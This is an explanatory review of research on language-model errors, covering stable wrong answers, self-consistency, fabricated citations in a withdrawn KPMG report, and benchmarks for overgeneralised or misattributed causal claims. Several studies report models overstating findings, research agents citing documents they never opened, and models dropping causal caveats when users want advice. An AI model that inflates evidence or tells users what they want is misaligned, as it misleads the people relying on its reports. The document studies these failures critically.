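Some errors look like misconceptions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Llama 3 8B Instruct was asked who was the first person during the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. It consistently answered Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model consistently answered that the mouse would ask for milk, as in a well-known children's book. The researchers searched the web for likely sources of such errors but did not trace them to the training data.

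Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made stable errors. The overlap should be larger if popular misconceptions explain most stable errors, though it may be low partly because Llama is the larger model and answers more questions correctly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found more overlap on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong (71%), compared with an expected 38% if their errors were unrelated.

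*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It compares five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after this stage, on 22,267 factual questions. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Each model made between 38 and 104 confident errors before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards, an increase of 10 to 35 times. When the researchers drew ten more samples for each confident error, 68.4% of the errors came back as the same invented answer.

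Accuracy also fell by about 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, but this is far too little to explain a tenfold increase in confident errors. The chat format was not the main reason either. In a separate comparison of three models, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals when both received the same kind of plain prompt. Limiting how strongly one post-training method could favour one answer over another reduced confident errors in one model by up to 35.3%. This is good evidence that post-training contributes to these errors, at least in models of this size.

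Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it. That drop is hard to reconcile with their finding that confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors. The 0.51 figure would make more sense if it described only the confident errors.

Reasoning may make errors more alike as well. Some models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and in Qwen3 users can turn this mode on or off. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used this to compare two Qwen3 models with themselves, drawing eight answers to each question on five tests. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, would match:

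C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers, nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. If a model gives 12 three times and 15 once, C = (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5.

Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. C also rose when the comparison was limited to problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, in all nine cases with enough such problems. The rise therefore doesn't seem to come only from reasoning solving the easier problems and leaving harder ones, on which the errors might be more alike anyway.

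With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, but repeating the question was less likely to expose the errors that remained.

Some errors that appear stable come from the test itself. A model may favour one position in a list of options and keep choosing "C" whatever C contains. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answers fell from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Resampling without shuffling would make these errors look stable. The answer key can also be wrong, or the question unanswerable. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* describes Med-HALT questions that refer to images the models never received.

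### Tests on newer models

The models in the three main studies had at most 72 billion parameters, and nearly all date from 2024 or earlier. Tests on more recent commercial models are fewer and mostly smaller. They also leave out much of what the older studies measured, such as how well different detectors work on stable errors alone.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the admission test for US law schools, sampling five answers per question. It describes their errors as "deterministic" and reports that a wrong answer typically appeared in all five samples. But by the paper's own counts, most of GPT-5's errors were unstable. With a single answer per question, GPT-5 was right on 97.3% of 1,037 questions, which leaves about 28 errors. Taking the most common of the five answers corrected 18 of them.

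On harder questions, strong agreement was a much weaker sign that an answer was right. Ding analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered GPQA questions 50 times each. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller check of three newer Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, 43% of answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which calls agreement "graded evidence, not certification", also found that wrong answers can agree as strongly as right ones.

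*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on contracts. Each model had to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The researchers asked for each judgement three times in each of four forms, 12 answers in total. One form, for example, showed only the statement to be judged, and another added 16 others. The researchers did not reword the statement.

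They tested three language models on 93 contracts, with one statement for each:

| Model | Same answer all 12 times | Of these, wrong | Share of all failures from these stable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 11 | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 6 | 42% |

The last column counts a few invalid responses as failures. When all 12 answers agreed, they were right 86% to 92% of the time, so agreement was useful evidence. But stable errors caused around half of the failures, and voting among the recorded answers could not have corrected them. Taking a majority of three answers from different forms changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for each model, and the effect was not clearly different from zero.

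A model that answers more consistently is not necessarily more reliable. In an earlier round with 30 contracts, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 contracts, and six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 contracts, and one of those answers was wrong.

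## Why is an invented fact easier to measure than a wrong causal claim?

Researchers tested nearly all the detectors described so far on questions with an answer key, such as trivia, exam problems and labelled contracts. A causal claim like "coffee prevents strokes" rarely has one. Several things make causal claims harder to score, though none completely separates them from other factual claims.

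### Fabricated citations in a KPMG report

A citation is about the easiest thing to check. In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on how companies use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the *Financial Times* that the document misdescribed their use of AI.

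GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checks all 45 of the report's citations. GPTZero sells a citation-checking tool, so it has an interest in finding errors, but it published its reasons for each verdict and anyone can repeat the searches. Five citations matched a real source. For 28 others, GPTZero found a likely source, but the title, author or date was wrong. It classified 16 of those 28 as hallucinations and was unsure about the other 12. The remaining 12 citations were too vague to match to any source.

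One citation attributes a 2019 document titled "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications" to the Japanese railway company JR East. The closest match is a press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", which does not mention AI. A person can check this in a few minutes without knowing anything about railways.

GPTZero also judged whether the sources supported what the report said, leaving out the 12 that it could not identify. Combining its two lists gives these counts:

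| Verdict on the citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a real source | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five real citations fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 hallucinated ones pointed towards a source that did. The UBS citation, for example, leads to a real article that does not describe AI agents. The numbers are small and GPTZero did not check every claim. Still, counting invented citations would have been a poor way to estimate how many of the report's claims had support.

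### What would have happened otherwise

A causal claim compares two situations, only one of which happened. Suppose a nurse drank coffee and did not have a stroke. To know whether the coffee prevented one, we would need to know whether the same nurse would have had a stroke without it. The effect is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with coffee and Y₀ is the outcome without it, but no document records both outcomes.

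A large sample does not remove the problem. Suppose 6,000 of the 12,000 nurses drank coffee and 95 of them had strokes, compared with 100 of the 6,000 who drank none. This is the 5% difference in the study. But the effect of coffee depends on how many of the same coffee drinkers would have had strokes without it. If 100 would have, coffee prevented five strokes. If 95 would have, perhaps because coffee drinkers smoke less, coffee had no effect. If 90 would have, coffee caused five strokes. The hospital records would be the same in all three cases.

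Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who drinks coffee, so that the two groups differ only by chance. They can also adjust for smoking and other differences, but then they have to assume they measured the ones that matter. Someone checking "coffee prevents strokes" therefore has to judge how a study was designed, not just find the right sentence in it.

Some causal questions have known answers. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a research problem and scores whether the resulting analysis recovers the causal quantity it was supposed to estimate. It also scores the choice of method, the design and the code separately, because code can run without an error message and still estimate the wrong thing. This works when the people who build the test know the answer in advance, but a user asking about coffee doesn't know it.

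Lookups are also imperfect, because no document records that Marsh and Oduya (2021) does not exist. We infer it from a failed search. The inference is strong for a journal article, because catalogues cover most journals, and weaker for a company web page, which may have moved. GPTZero's tool flags every citation it cannot verify online, and the company acknowledges that this produces more false alarms.

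### Right direction, wrong strength

If the study found 5%, then 15% is wrong. A causal claim can be right in direction but too strong. A model might write any of these:

- Coffee drinkers in the study had fewer strokes.
- Coffee may lower the risk of stroke.
- Coffee lowers the risk of stroke.
- Coffee prevents strokes.

The first sentence reports what the researchers observed. If later trials showed that coffee reduces strokes by 1%, the third would be true, but the fourth would still suggest far more than the evidence supports.

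A test that marks answers right or wrong has to set which wordings in this list count as errors. Suppose a model answers the question ten times and writes "may lower" four times, "lowers" three times and "prevents" three times. The error rate is 30% if only "prevents" counts as an error and 60% if "lowers" counts too. Any published rate of overgeneralisation depends on a choice like this.

Factual claims can also be partly right. GPTZero gave the label "partial support" to seven of the 33 citations it judged, including one where the report's user numbers for a health company seemed to be three years old. But anyone can say how far off a number is, while there is no agreed way to measure the difference between "lowers" and "prevents".

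### True statements with a false link between them

Programs that check long texts often split them into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense alone, and compare each with documents. This works well for a fabricated figure, which is false regardless of the surrounding sentences, but less well for a causal error, because the error may lie in how two true sentences are connected.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses "misleading" for text that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Splitting such a text into separate claims can remove the implication, and the error with it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found that none of the work it covers offers a criterion that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

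Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025), in *CLEAR-3K*, tested the explanatory link between two statements separately from the facts in them. They collected about 3,000 pairs of statements from school textbooks and exams and asked 21 open models whether the second statement explains the first. In one pair, the first statement is that the cerebellum coordinates movement, and the second is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing and sneezing. Both are true, but the second does not explain the first.

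Qwen3-32B correctly answered "no" for 90% of the pairs that contained a false statement, but for only 69% of the pairs in which both statements were true and unconnected. Of the 21 models, 20 showed a difference in the same direction. This difference may exaggerate how much harder it is to judge links than facts, because a false statement might also fail to explain the other statement in its pair, which can give the model a second reason to answer "no".

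Larger models accepted links more often. The smallest Llama model recognised 12% of the real explanations and rejected 87% of the false ones, while the largest recognised 85% and rejected 64%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models mistake similar topics for an explanation. Their evidence is fairly weak, because Qwen3-14B's average similarity score was 0.58 for the false links it accepted and 0.55 for those it rejected, and scores within each group varied much more than that. The newest of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

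### Misleading stories made of true events

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built whole stories out of true statements. Their test, MontageLie, starts from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, split each summary into events in the order they happened. A program then shuffled the events, and the model was told to write a new story by adding them one at a time, as if each happened after the ones before it.

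In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version says she went out with John before the violence, as if that had provoked Mike. Every event is real, but the changed order shifts the blame to Amy.

The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs that end up in the wrong order:

D = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

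where n is the number of events. With five events there are ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives D = 0.1. Each summary received four false versions, from heavily shuffled (D between 0.80 and 0.90) to almost intact (0.05 to 0.15). The almost intact ones should be the hardest to detect.

Two annotators checked 200 of the false stories and found that, at each level of shuffling, at least 98% kept the original events and at least 96% changed the meaning. The team also had the model retell the true and false versions with devices such as flashbacks, in case detectors reacted to an unusual order of telling, but the scores hardly changed.

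The table shows how well four methods distinguished the true summaries from the false stories, with the source text available. FactScore checks atomic claims, and AlignScore checks sentences.

| Method | AUROC, average | Heavily shuffled | Almost intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore with GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini judging the whole text | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
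| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

FactScore performed at chance, as we should expect, because it checks each claim alone and every claim was true. The same model did better when given the whole text, but it still ranked more than a third of the pairs incorrectly.

DoveScore is what Zheng and colleagues propose instead. It separates events from descriptions such as "octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence, and checks each of them against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, as they occur in the source and as they occur in the new text, and compares the two orders:

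score = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and S_O is 1 minus the degree of shuffling. If a story has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but 60% of the event pairs are in the wrong order, checking claim by claim gives it a score of 1. DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52.

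DoveScore is much better than FactScore, but only 0.01 better than asking the same model about the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest stories. Its advantage is that it can show which events are out of order.

MontageLie also tests a fairly easy kind of link. The source shows when each event happened, so a careful reader can compare the two orders of events without knowing anything about causes. The annotators judged whether the meaning had changed, but not whether readers would infer a false cause. A transcript records that Mike was violent before Amy went out with John, but no source records the link between coffee and strokes in the same way.

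### Judging the judgement

Whether a text misleads depends partly on who reads it. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three researchers marked errors in 240 short texts that models wrote from data about the weather, ice hockey, phones and other subjects. The error categories included "incorrect fact", where the text contradicts the data, and "misleading", such as writing that someone "used to be" an actor when nothing in the data suggests that they stopped.

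The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the number of errors in each text, alpha was 0.55 for incorrect facts and 0.03 for misleading statements. When the study compared the average number of errors for each model, alpha rose to 0.81 for incorrect facts, but agreement on misleading statements was still no better than chance.

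Two language models used as judges disagreed in a similar way. In the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 167 incorrect facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 218. For misleading passages, the counts were 7 and 57.

These texts contain few causal claims, so the result applies to such claims only by analogy. The annotators also worked from a short definition of "misleading", and might have agreed more often with a more detailed one. Causal claims are also harder to judge because the judge has to know both the subject and the methods used to study it. Two epidemiologists might read the same nurses study and disagree about whether the researchers adjusted for enough confounders.

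### PremiseCheck and errors of judgement

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares factual errors with errors of judgement in peer review, where experts comment on a research paper before publication. A comment contains a factual error if it makes a claim about the paper that the paper does not support, such as that an experiment is missing when it is there. It contains an error of judgement if, for example, the concern is unimportant or the request is unreasonable.

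PremiseCheck has GPT-5.5 rewrite the comment as one to six premises, without seeing the paper. For example, the question "Did the authors test other models?" becomes the premise that they did not. A cheaper model, Jev, then gives the probability that each premise holds for the paper. Premises about the field in general go through a separate check. The comment receives the lowest of these probabilities, because one false premise makes it factually wrong.

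Song and colleagues compared this with a single judgement by GPT-5.5, which read the paper and the comment and estimated whether the main criticism was correct. The table gives the AUROC for both methods. The labels in the rows that include judgement come from broader expert ratings of the comments.

| Reviews | Errors counted | Number of errors | PremiseCheck | GPT-5.5, single judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
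| Natural science | Factual only | 65 | 0.675 | 0.678 |
| Natural science | Including judgement | 315 | 0.535 | 0.578 |
| Machine learning | Factual only | 46 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Machine learning | Including judgement | 16 | 0.599 | 0.815 |

PremiseCheck and the single judgement did about equally well on factual errors, but PremiseCheck did worse when errors of judgement counted too. In natural science the difference was statistically significant, but the single judgement's score also dropped, to not far above chance. In machine learning the single judgement seems to have done better when both kinds of error counted, which would be surprising if errors of judgement were always harder to find. With 16 errors, though, a few comments could account for much of the gap.

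Taking the lowest probability may be part of the reason, because a comment can exaggerate a small flaw even when all its premises are true. In a separate comparison on the machine learning reviews, Song and colleagues used the average instead. AUROC fell from 0.618 to 0.594 for factual errors and rose from 0.533 to 0.547 for the broader label.

They also tried asking Jev about each premise in 16 phrasings and averaging the answers. On reviews of papers about language technology, this raised the AUROC from 0.631 to 0.657. Rewording alone did not help, since eight versions of the question whether the paper *supports* the premise scored 0.630, the same as one version. Eight versions of the question whether the paper *contradicts* the premise scored 0.676. When a paper doesn't mention a premise, asking about support makes a correct comment look suspect, but asking about contradiction does not.

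Even separating the two kinds of error takes judgement. Two members of the team each sorted 178 comments that experts had marked as incorrect, with reasons. One classed 65 as errors of fact and 80 as errors of judgement, while the other classed 53 as fact and 91 as judgement. They left the rest as unclear. They agreed on 140 comments, or 79%. By either count, a test restricted to factual errors would have left out most of the mistakes the experts explained.

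### Hard facts and easy causal claims

Some causal claims are easy to refute. A cause cannot come after its effect, so anyone who knows that Mike was violent before Amy met John can reject the story that her outing provoked him. A single coffee drinker who has had a stroke refutes the claim "Coffee prevents every stroke". School science contains many explanations that experts settled long ago, so Liu and colleagues could take the answers for CLEAR-3K from textbooks and exams.

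Facts can still be slow to check and open to dispute. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) had two experts compare individual statements in generated conclusions with published medical reviews. They took about six minutes per statement and agreed on only 69% of 129 judgements about whether the review supported the statement. Some of this disagreement may come from causal claims, since health conclusions are often about what a treatment does.

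Song and colleagues had the same difficulty with their factual labels. They examined 50 factual errors that PremiseCheck had missed in the language technology reviews and judged 20 of the labels questionable.

Even one percentage in the KPMG report is open to argument. The report cites KPMG's own research for its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, but a KPMG survey published the same month gives 71%. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, treats the 55% figure as a hallucination that contradicts the company's research, while GPTZero allows that there may be a plausible explanation. The survey figure is for executives who call AI *a* top priority, and fewer would presumably call it *their* top priority. Settling the matter would require KPMG's data.

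The difference between checking facts and checking causal claims is therefore one of degree, and depends largely on whether someone has already found the answer and written it down. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a causal claim, but a checker can look it up because researchers spent decades establishing it. There may be no way to find out what a cup of coffee cost in a particular village café in 1974, even though the price is a plain fact.

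## How are errors about cause and scope measured?

When nobody has recorded the right answer to a causal question, many researchers compare the model's claim with the text it was summarising. Others compare it with a dataset or with the model's earlier judgements.

Whether a test compares a summary with the paper's claims or with its evidence determines which errors the test can find. Suppose a paper reports that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes, and a model summarises this as "coffee prevents strokes". The summary misreports the paper. If the paper itself claims that coffee prevents strokes, the same summary reports the claim accurately, although the evidence is no better.

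### From "linked to" to "causes"

Researchers who study health news have long graded sentences by how strongly they assert a cause. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, use four levels, shown here with coffee examples:

| Level | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | Coffee drinkers have as many strokes as other people. |
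| 1 | Correlation | Coffee is linked to fewer strokes. |
| 2 | Conditional causation | Coffee may prevent strokes. |
| 3 | Causation | Coffee prevents strokes. |

A press release counts as exaggerating if its main finding has a higher level than that of the paper's abstract, and as downplaying if it has a lower one. By expert labels from two earlier studies, 144 of 663 press releases exaggerated (22%), 113 downplayed (17%) and the rest matched.

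Automating this was difficult. The best classifier in 2021, trained on 100 labelled pairs and 200 labelled sentences, reached about 48% precision and recall. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, found that direct causal claims were the hardest to classify and correlational claims the easiest. This may be because correlational claims use a few stock phrases such as "associated with", while many verbs can express a cause. Direct causal claims are also the ones a checker most needs to recognise.

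The scale doesn't measure scope. "Coffee prevents strokes in nurses under 55" and "coffee prevents strokes in everyone" are both at level 3, so the scale wouldn't detect the error if a summary replaced one with the other.

It also assumes that the source's wording is justified. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a classifier to grade the conclusions of 81,132 studies that, like the nurses study, only observed people. It found a causal claim in 31% of them. Some of these claims may be justified, but a summary that copied an unjustified one would count as faithful. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing a paper's claims with the evidence in its body. Its labels come from eight language models, adjusted using peer reviewers' comments, so they contain some of those models' mistakes.

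Another approach measures how certain the wording sounds. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that overclaiming has no dedicated metric and uses certainty as a partial substitute. It scores the certainty of each sentence from 1 to 6 and averages the scores over the answer. But certain wording isn't always overclaiming, since a well-supported claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer" should sound certain. Averaging can also miss errors, because a single overconfident sentence may hardly change the score of a long answer.

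### Summaries that go further than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured scope as well as tense and advice. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts from leading journals and 600 on 100 full medical articles. They coded a text as having a broad conclusion if its results included at least one of the following:

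- a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a finding in the present tense, such as "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" instead of "had";
- a recommendation, such as that patients should consider a Mediterranean diet.

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two different doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

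Two experts coded the texts, and a third person coded 100 of them without knowing who or what had written each one. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They agreed much more than coders usually do on whether a text is "misleading", because they only had to recognise grammatical forms.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized all 100, 89 of its summaries had one, an excess of 69 percentage points. The table shows this excess for the six models that received all three prompts: a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

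| Model | Plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude. Newer models were often worse than older ones. With the plain request, for example, the excess was 31 points for LLaMA 2 and 69 for LLaMA 3.3. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, at 21 points.

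For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds ratio for broad conclusions was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions, but an odds ratio compares odds, p/(1 − p), not probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, the odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, or a probability of 76%, so the models' summaries would be about twice as likely to contain a broad conclusion.

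Results also varied widely among the models behind the combined figure. Converted to odds ratios, the study's separate estimates are about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The human writers were experts addressing other experts, so the models might compare more favorably with university press offices.

Peters and Chin-Yee deliberately did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader conclusions. Changing "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes" to "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" counts as overgeneralising, even though neither sentence mentions a cause and the second may be true. The coding also misses summaries that make an already broad conclusion broader. This matters less for the medical abstracts, because 80 of the 100 had no broad conclusion. When told to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of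 73 of those 80.

The harm a generic does depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople thought that generics applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still on both. A scientist may read "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" more narrowly than a patient does.

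### Research reports by 2026 models

The closest test of 2026 models uses a different task, so its rates can't be compared with those above. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines long reports by systems that search for documents and cite them. It uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify.

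The SmoothScore method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, a language model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for limits, exceptions and contrary results. The program groups this evidence by topic. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more counts as materially smoothed and 4 or more as severe.

One report claimed that three techniques together would let very large models grow without responding much more slowly. The cited documents showed that each technique could save computation in particular settings, but none had tested all three together. The claim scored 3. Checking each technique separately could easily have turned up support for all of them.

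The table shows the range of results across four sets of research questions.

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
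| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions. Their scores were identical 58% of the time and within one point 96% of the time. The judge model agreed with one of them about as often, but that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more.

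The problem arises partly because the systems seldom read the documents they cite. On the largest question set, Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%; for the rest, they relied on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match each claim to its evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

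SmoothScore can detect a conclusion that does not account for contrary evidence in the cited documents, which a comparison of verb tenses cannot. But it covers only those documents, so a report on coffee that cited three favourable studies and left out ten unfavourable ones could receive a perfect score.

### Choosing the wrong cause

Besides exaggerating, a model can make a causal error by reversing cause and effect, or by naming as a cause something that is true but had no influence. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds these errors into a multiple-choice test so that they can be counted. The test has 4,145 short texts, each with three questions: what caused an event, what a new action would do, and what would have happened if the past had been different.

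The wrong options belong to four classes. For a text in which brake failure caused a car crash, they might look like this:

- irrelevant fact: the car was on Main Street, which is true but did not cause the crash;
- causal reversal: the crash made the brakes fail;
- contradictory statement: the brakes were working;
- unfounded statement: the driver was asleep, which the text never mentions.

The next table shows how Gemini 3 Flash's errors were divided among these classes.

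| Class of error | What caused it? | What would a new action do? | What if the past had differed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 46% | 21% | 16% |
| Unfounded statement | 29% | 46% | 51% |
| Contradictory statement | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Causal reversal | 14% | 15% | 7% |

When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a stated cause, it most often picked a true but irrelevant detail. A checker who only confirmed that the answer appeared in the text would have accepted it. On the hypothetical questions, the model more often chose an answer the text did not support.

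Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about causes, 82% of those about new actions and 72% of those about a different past. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same, at 94%, 82% and 73%. People scored 96%, 93% and 91%. These percentages do not measure how often a model makes such errors in its own writing, where it is not given a tempting wrong option.

METER counts an answer as correct if it follows from the text, whether or not the text is true. If a passage stated that coffee had prevented a nurse's stroke, for example, "coffee" would be the correct answer. METER also excludes cause-and-effect pairs that models could recognise without the text. It therefore measures how well a model follows a causal account, but not whether the model would notice that the account is wrong.

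### Data that show no effect

Psychologists have a simple way to test whether people see causes that aren't there. They show them a series of patients, some of whom took a pill and some of whom recovered, and ask how well the pill works. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave this task to three models from 2024. One possible set of data looks like this:

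| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

The difference in recovery rates is

ΔP = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0,

so the data give no reason to think that the pill works. Someone who noticed only the 40 patients who took it and recovered might conclude otherwise.

Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 such scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients with equal recovery rates. They asked models to rate the treatment on a scale from 0 (did not work) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). The median rating was about 76 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude did 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%.

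Some scenarios used real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever. A high rating in these scenarios contradicts the data but agrees with medical knowledge, so it is unclear whether it is an error. However, ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases, so prior knowledge does not explain the high ratings.

A bigger weakness is that no scenario included a treatment that worked. If the models had also rated an effective treatment 50, we would conclude that they favour the middle of the scale, not that they see false causes. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers, and their study had no human participants for comparison.

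*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested newer models and let them answer in their own words. Six scenarios described companies whose results after adopting AI could have other explanations. In one, staff wrote reports 40% faster, but the company had also improved its procedures. One version of the prompt asked for an academic examination of the data, and the other asked for advice to use at a management meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause.

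Each model answered 60 prompts of each kind:

| Model | Cautious when analysing | Cautious when advising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% |

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, where users wanted a proposal or a justification, only one answer in 200 was cautious. Repeating those requests would have exposed almost none of the errors, because the models left out the warning nearly every time. In a second experiment, Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the share of cautious answers rose to between 73% and 100%.

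The academic prompt contained the same phrase about causal relationships, so the models may have been responding to the mention of causes more than to the academic setting. All the prompts were in Japanese and about one subject, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of these grades and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were for Opus 4.7's own advice. The evidence was also weak in every scenario, so a model that warned about other causes regardless of the evidence would have scored perfectly.

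### Ranking reasons for and against

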